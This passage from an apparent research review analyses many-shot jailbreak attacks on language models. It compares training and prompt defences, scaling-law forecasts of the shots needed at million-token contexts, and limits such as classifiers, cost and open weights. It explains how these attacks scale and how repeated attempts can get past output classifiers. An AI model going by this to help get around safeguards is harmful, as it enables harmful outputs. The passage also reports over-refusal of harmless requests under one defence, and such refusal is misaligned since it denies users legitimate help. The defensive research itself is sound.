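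Other training methods have had clearer side effects. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, tested two methods designed for attacks spread over several turns of conversation. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MTSA, which uses reinforcement learning, lowered the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking on HarmBench from 63.5% to 28.0%, and MUSE, which uses DPO, lowered it to 25.0%. MUSE also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused on one test, XSTest, from 9.0% to 28.0%. Neither method targets many-shot prompts specifically, which may be why they protect less well than the fine-tuning by Ackerman and Panickssery, although the two studies also used different requests and judges.

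### Defences in the prompt

A developer can also add text to the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. Anil and colleagues put a warning at both ends of the prompt, telling Claude 2.0 that the question might be a trick and that it was free to refuse. With 205 shots, the warning reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, and it also kept the rate low for shorter prompts. When the team instead put 20 examples of refusals at the start, the rate fell only to 54%.

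According to the paper's main text, this test used deception questions, but an appendix describes 256 questions from all the harm categories. The appendix is probably right, because the 61% success rate here is closer to the 59% average over the four categories at 205 shots than to the 73% for deception alone. The team left the warning's effect on the model's usefulness for ordinary requests to future work.

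Chen and colleagues found that a single refusal can work as a defense if it comes at the end of the prompt. Their method, SafeEnd, adds one fixed harmful request and a refusal of it after the user's final question. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this reduced the attack success rate on HarmBench from 63.5% to 4.2%. The 63.5% figure is uncertain, because the paper reports it for 32 shots in the main comparison and for 64 in a later test.

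The effect of position is relevant to the scaling laws. The next table converts the success rates into log odds, the scale on which evidence adds up in the Bayesian law.

| Position of the refusal | Success rate | Fall in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | – |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 0.23 |
| Middle of the demonstrations | 42.5% | 0.86 |
| After the final question | 4.2% | 3.68 |

In the Bayesian law, the order of the shots doesn't matter, so a refusal should have the same effect at the start as in the middle. But its effect was almost four times as large in the middle. After the final question it was 16 times as large as at the start, although a refusal there also separates the question from the reply, which the law doesn't cover. A law that treats all shots alike can describe an average attack reasonably well and still give badly wrong predictions for a defence that depends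 on position.

Chen and colleagues explain both the attack and the defence as a temporary form of fine-tuning. They measured the internal vector for a fixed harmful question in two models, and found that it moved steadily away from the region associated with refusal as the number of demonstrations increased from 1 to 16. In their derivation, n demonstrations shift the vector by approximately

−(η/n)·(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

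Here gᵢ is the push from shot i, and η is the step size. If the shots are alike, the sum grows in proportion to n and dividing by n cancels the growth. The formula then gives the same shift for 100 shots as for one, so it doesn't explain why longer attacks work better.

The explanation of the defence also has a gap. These models process text from left to right, so the final refusal, which comes after the question, can't push the question's internal vector back as described. It must act on the reply that follows.

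The defence may work even if the theory behind it is wrong. The model is unlikely to be simply repeating the refusal it has just read, whatever the user asked, because refusals of harmless requests on XSTest barely rose, from 9.0% to 9.2%, and scores on ordinary benchmarks fell by at most half a point for this model. Attacks with up to 256 shots succeeded at most 4.2% of the time in all four models that Chen and colleagues tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

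These experiments used existing attacks that weren't designed to get around an added refusal. Prompt defences also work only where the developer controls what the model reads, and when a company releases a model's weights, users write the whole prompt themselves. Ackerman and Panickssery recommend fine-tuning for such models but acknowledge that anyone with the weights can undo it with further training.

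## Forecasts and tests at longer context lengths

If safety training lowers only the prior in the Bayesian law or raises only the intercept in the power law, the attack needs more shots but still succeeds with enough of them. The two laws give very different estimates of how many more it needs. To judge whether the attack still fits into a model's context window, a developer needs to know which estimate to use, and whether a law fitted to short prompts holds for long ones at all.

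### The delay under each law

The table below uses made-up constants for a single yes-or-no question. With no shots, the model gives the harmful answer 1% of the time before safety training, and safety training makes that answer 100 or 10,000 times less likely. The three middle columns show how many shots it takes to raise the probability of the harmful answer to 50%. The last column gives the probability with no shots at which the attack would need 2,900 shots, about as many as fit into a million tokens at 340 tokens per shot.

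| Law | Start at 1% | Start at 0.01% | Start at 0.0001% | Start at which the attack needs 2,900 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, evidence of 0.277 per shot | 17 | 33 | 50 | 10⁻³⁴⁹ |
| Bayesian, evidence of 0.104 per shot | 44 | 88 | 133 | 10⁻¹³¹ |
| Diminishing evidence, β = 0.2 | 44 | 105 | 175 | 10⁻⁵⁷ |
| Diminishing evidence, β = 0.5 | 44 | 177 | 399 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Power law, α = 0.5 | 44 | 177 | 397 | 10⁻¹⁶ |
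| Power law, α = 0.2 | 12,900 | 414,000 | 3.1 million | 3% |

The power laws have no floor, and they start at one shot because they have no finite value at zero shots. The rows for diminishing evidence use the law from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, in which total evidence grows in proportion to n^(1−β).

Cutting the starting probability of a harmful answer from 1% to 0.01% doubles the starting NLL, from 4.6 to 9.2, and roughly doubles the log of the odds against that answer. Under the power law, doubling the intercept multiplies the number of shots needed by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5 and 32 when α is 0.2. Under the Bayesian law, the same cut adds ln 100 divided by the evidence per shot, or about 17 shots when that evidence is 0.277, regardless of where the curve started. If each shot adds less evidence than the last, the number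 of shots needed is multiplied by about 2^(1/(1−β)), or 2.4 when β is 0.2.

The diminishing-evidence law gives a delay between those of the other two laws only if β is smaller than 1 − α. When α and β are both 0.5, its delays are nearly the same as the power law's. With a β of 0.8, the hundredfold cut would multiply the number of shots by 32, as it would under a power law with an α of 0.2.

The two laws also predict different benefits from further training. Under the Bayesian law, a second hundredfold cut in the starting probability adds no more to the number of shots an attack needs than the first did. Under the power law with α = 0.5, the first cut adds 133 shots and the second adds 220. A developer therefore has a reason to keep lowering the starting probability if the power law holds, but would do better to reduce the evidence per shot if the Bayesian law does.

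Within the power law, the exponent matters even more than the choice between laws. Curves for long prepared replies are poor for estimating it because their shallow slopes mostly reflect the wording. With an exponent of 0.08, doubling the intercept would multiply the number of shots needed by nearly 6,000, yet the success rate for deception on Claude 2.0 reached 73% within 205 shots.

If the Bayesian law is right, a low starting probability helps little against a full window, as the last column shows. A developer could not aim for or check a probability as low as 10⁻³⁴⁹. Even 10⁻¹⁶ would be impossible to confirm for an open-ended request, because seeing one failure would take more than 10¹⁶ sampled replies. With an exponent of 0.2, by contrast, a model that gives the harmful answer 3% of the time at one shot is safe by this standard up to 2,900 shots.

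An attacker can reverse the delay by raising the starting probability. When Anil and colleagues combined the demonstrations with an unrelated jailbreak, the rate of harmful replies to requests about illegal or regulated goods rose at every prompt length. If a second jailbreak makes the harmful answer 100 times more likely at the start, it exactly cancels a hundredfold cut in that probability under any of these laws. The power law predicts the longer delay at these settings, so a developer who relies on it would lose more of the protection they expected.

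### Context windows in late 2026

Leading models now accept about a million tokens. Anthropic's developer page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a context window of 1 million tokens for a model released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for the prompt and up to 128,000 for the reply. A 922,000-token prompt could hold about 2,700 shots at 340 tokens each.

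The longest context windows have hardly grown in recent years. Some models could take a million tokens in early 2024, and Anil and colleagues cite 10 million from that time. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* lists an input limit of 1,048,576 tokens for a 2025 model. The main change is that million-token windows have become common. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million tokens for several recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5.

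A product may offer a shorter context window than its underlying model supports. The same help page lists 500,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5 in paid chat plans, while Anthropic's developer page *Claude Fable 5* lists 1 million. Models that the help page doesn't name get 200,000 tokens, enough for roughly 590 shots.

A shorter context window is a defence, although Anil and colleagues consider it undesirable because it makes the model less useful. How well it works depends on how far training has already delayed the attack. Under the power law with α = 0.5 and a starting probability of 0.0001%, the attack in the table needs 397 shots, or about 135,000 tokens if each shot takes 340, so a window of 100,000 tokens would stop it but one of 200,000 would not. Under the Bayesian law with evidence of 0.277, the attack needs only 17,000 tokens, and no window of a useful size would stop it.

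### How far the forecasts extrapolate

Most of the fitted curves are based on prompts far shorter than a million tokens. A million-token prompt is at least 135 times as long as any in Arora and colleagues' fits to released models, and about 120 times as long as Ackerman and Panickssery's longest prompts. The steering experiments by Bigelow and colleagues used up to 128 shots, but each was a short question with a one-word answer, so the prompts were probably only several thousand tokens long. Anil and colleagues used longer prompts, of nearly 70,000 tokens, but a million tokens is still about 14 times that length.

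Extrapolating this far may not mislead the developer of a poorly defended model. At 205 shots, the attack succeeded on 39% of violent or hateful requests to Claude 2.0, the lowest rate among the four categories of forbidden request. The log odds of a harmful reply had risen by 1.40 since 64 shots. If they kept rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of shots, the success rate at 2,900 shots would be 94%, compared with practically 100% if they rose linearly with the number of shots. Both figures assume that the model would eventually comply with every request, but a developer would conclude from either one that the attack works.

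The choice of law matters much more for a well-defended model, whose failures are still too rare to measure at the tested lengths. Errors in the fitted constants can also change the forecast for such a model considerably. In the table, a power law with a starting probability of 0.01% and an α of 0.5 predicts that the attack needs 177 shots. If the true α is 10% lower, at 0.45, the attack needs 314 shots, which is 77% more. If the evidence per shot in the Bayesian law is 10% lower than estimated, the forecast rises only from 33 shots to 37. This small change makes Bayesian forecasts look more reliable than they are, because choosing the wrong law can cause a much larger error than a wrong constant.

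Ackerman and Panickssery forecast that harmful replies will return in their fine-tuned Llama model at about 32,000 tokens. This extrapolation is modest by comparison, extending to only about five times as many shots as their longest test. Other researchers have since run models from the same family, though not the fine-tuned version, on prompts of about 128,000 tokens.

### Evidence that length itself matters

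Tests at longer context lengths are the strongest reason to doubt both the power law and the Bayesian law. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They measured the attack success rate on 50 harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge, and ran each experiment five times, changing the order of the demonstrations each time.

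In most models, the success rate first peaked within about a thousand tokens, then fell, and rose again near the maximum length. The power law and the Bayesian law only produce rising curves, so neither can reproduce the fall. The bounded power law, the log-logistic curve and the law with diminishing evidence can't reproduce it either, as long as each shot counts in favour of the harmful behaviour.

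Kim and colleagues also found that the success rate depended more on the prompt's total length in tokens than on the number of demonstrations, which mainly affected when the rate began to fall. They compared sets in which 128, 512 or 2,048 demonstrations filled the same 128,000 tokens, averaging about 1,000, 250 or 60 tokens each.

By itself, this result is compatible with the Bayesian law, since the efficiency K can rise with the length of a demonstration, as it did on synthetic data. It is also compatible with the power law if the intercept varies with demonstration length. But given this result, constants fitted to short demonstrations can't be used to forecast an attack with long ones, or the reverse, without adjusting for length.

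Comparing harmful and harmless demonstrations raises a more serious challenge. In the Llama models especially, harmless demonstrations led to harmful replies about as often as harmful ones, or more often. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models develop a general tendency to answer whatever the user asks, rather than learning a specifically harmful pattern from the prompt.

The Bayesian law has trouble explaining this. Suppose the two hypotheses are an assistant that answers everything and a cautious one that refuses harmful requests. Both would answer a harmless question the same way, so P+ and P− are equal for a harmless demonstration, and the evidence per shot is K·ln 1, which is zero. If the cautious assistant also refused 5% of harmless questions, each answered one would add ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05, with K = 1. But if it answered only 5% of harmful requests, a harmful demonstration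 would add ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0, with the same K. The law can therefore explain a small effect from harmless demonstrations, but not one as large as that of harmful demonstrations.

Another explanation is that refusal becomes less reliable in long prompts, whatever they contain. Kim and colleagues relate their results to earlier findings that models perform worse on long texts and make less use of material in the middle. In the Bayesian law, this would mean that the prior drifts upwards as the prompt grows. A fit to short prompts would miss this drift, so a forecast based on it would overestimate the number of shots an attacker needs in a long prompt.

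Arora and colleagues may have missed such an effect because they left out the last tenth of each window, where many models deteriorated. Their fits therefore describe models working normally, but a forecast for a full window also has to cover the range where models may not work normally. The deterioration might make an attack less effective, for instance by making replies incoherent, but the late rise that Kim and colleagues measured suggests that it can also make an attack more effective.

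### Reasons for caution about the length results

Kim and colleagues put an instruction before the demonstrations, which complicates their findings. They tried three versions, from harmless to openly malicious. With the harmless version, the models mostly resisted the attack, and the main change was the rise near the maximum length. The early peak and the fall appeared clearly only with the two malicious versions. This suggests that the malicious instructions caused the early peak and that their influence faded as more text followed.

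As a made-up example, suppose the log odds of a harmful reply are −4 without any instruction. The instruction adds 4 at first but loses half its effect every 4,000 tokens, while every 1,000 tokens of demonstrations add 0.03. The success rate is then 42% at 500 tokens, 4% at 16,000 and 46% at 128,000. The demonstrations contribute the same evidence per token throughout, as in the simplest Bayesian law, and the success rate falls at first only because the instruction's effect fades faster than the evidence builds up. If something like this is happening, the fall doesn't refute either law for a plain many-shot jailbreak.

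The comparisons of length, topic and harmfulness all used one of the malicious instructions. That weakens the finding about harmless demonstrations, because the instruction had pushed the model towards complying before any demonstrations appeared. Repeating the comparisons without the instruction would show how much of the effect comes from the demonstrations or the length alone.

Kim and colleagues also used a different measure. They judged the model's replies, while the power laws come from the NLL of prepared ones. For long replies, a fall in the success rate could easily go unnoticed in the NLL, since a drop from 40% to 10% on a question would add only 1.39 to a total of several hundred. A smooth power law for long replies is therefore no evidence against the fall. The same drop would be obvious for yes-or-no questions, but the published curves for those come from different models and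 shorter prompts.

The test set had only 50 requests, so at a success rate of 30% the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points. Running each experiment five times doesn't reduce this margin much, because every run used the same requests. The error bars show only the variation between different orders of the demonstrations. Comparisons between curves are more precise than the margin suggests, since every curve covers the same 50 requests. The researchers excluded requests that any of their reference models answered without demonstrations under the harmless instruction. This makes the set harder than most, so its success rates can't be compared directly with those from other studies.

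The pattern may also depend on the models. Most results come from 2024 open models, and one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, behaved differently from the others, showing a clear weakness only at 128,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which part of a model's design or training causes the pattern. Developers extend context windows in different ways, and a model trained on many long documents might not show the late rise.

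### What the length results imply about safety training

Kim and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the same model that Arora and colleagues compared before and after post-training. As the Bayesian account would predict, attacks on the base model succeeded more often after harmful demonstrations than after harmless ones. Attacks on the instruction-tuned version succeeded more often after harmless demonstrations. This version resisted harmful demonstrations better than the base model but was more vulnerable to harmless ones.

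This reversal suggests that post-training changed how much evidence each kind of demonstration provides. If it had only lowered the prior, both kinds would have taken effect later, but the kind that provided more evidence before post-training would still have provided more afterwards. The result comes from one model, however, and the added instruction may have affected the two versions differently, since instruction tuning trains a model to follow instructions.

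Meta may also have trained Llama 3.1 specifically against many-shot jailbreaking. According to Kim and colleagues, the developers reported that supervised fine-tuning had improved the model's defence against it. This would help explain why harmful demonstrations lost more of their effect than harmless ones. The comparison by Arora and colleagues may therefore show the effects of some targeted training as well as general safety training.

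None of these long-prompt experiments included a model from 2026. Zhang and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, but with at most 12 demonstrations. Forecasting results for a current model at a million tokens therefore means extrapolating to a different model as well as to a much longer prompt.

### Limits on the attack in deployed systems

The scaling laws describe what a model would write, but users may not receive that output because a company can add classifiers, separate systems that check the prompt or the reply for harmful content. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 has safety classifiers that can decline requests. Claude Mythos 5 has the same capabilities without these classifiers, and Anthropic offers it only in a limited release. OpenAI uses automated checks designed to block harmful responses from GPT-6 Astra.

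A classifier that checks replies limits the attack differently from a lower prior. Suppose it catches 95% of harmful replies, regardless of prompt length. Then at most 5% of attempts succeed, even with enough shots to make the model comply every time. In the power law, the check acts like a floor of about 3.0 on the negative log of the success probability. The protection is weaker against repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success.

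A classifier that checks prompts could make longer attacks less effective than shorter ones. If it had only a 1% chance of detecting each harmful demonstration, independently of the others, it would miss a prompt with 10 of them 90% of the time, but one with 205 only 13% of the time. It would almost never miss a prompt with 2,900. In practice, the detections are unlikely to be independent, because a classifier that misses one demonstration will tend to miss similar ones. The advantage disappears if attackers can use harmless demonstrations instead, which Kim and colleagues found work as well as harmful ones on some models. The classifier could then detect only the final question, so checking the reply would matter more.

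Access is another limit, because the basic form of the attack requires a developer's interface. Anil and colleagues note that consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented conversation history. Cost is much less of an obstacle. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so filling a million-token window would cost about $8, and a prompt as long as the longest in the original experiments would cost less than 60 cents.

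These limits apply only while a company controls access to the model. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can leave out the classifiers, so the number of shots the attack needs still directly measures such a model's robustness to long prompts.
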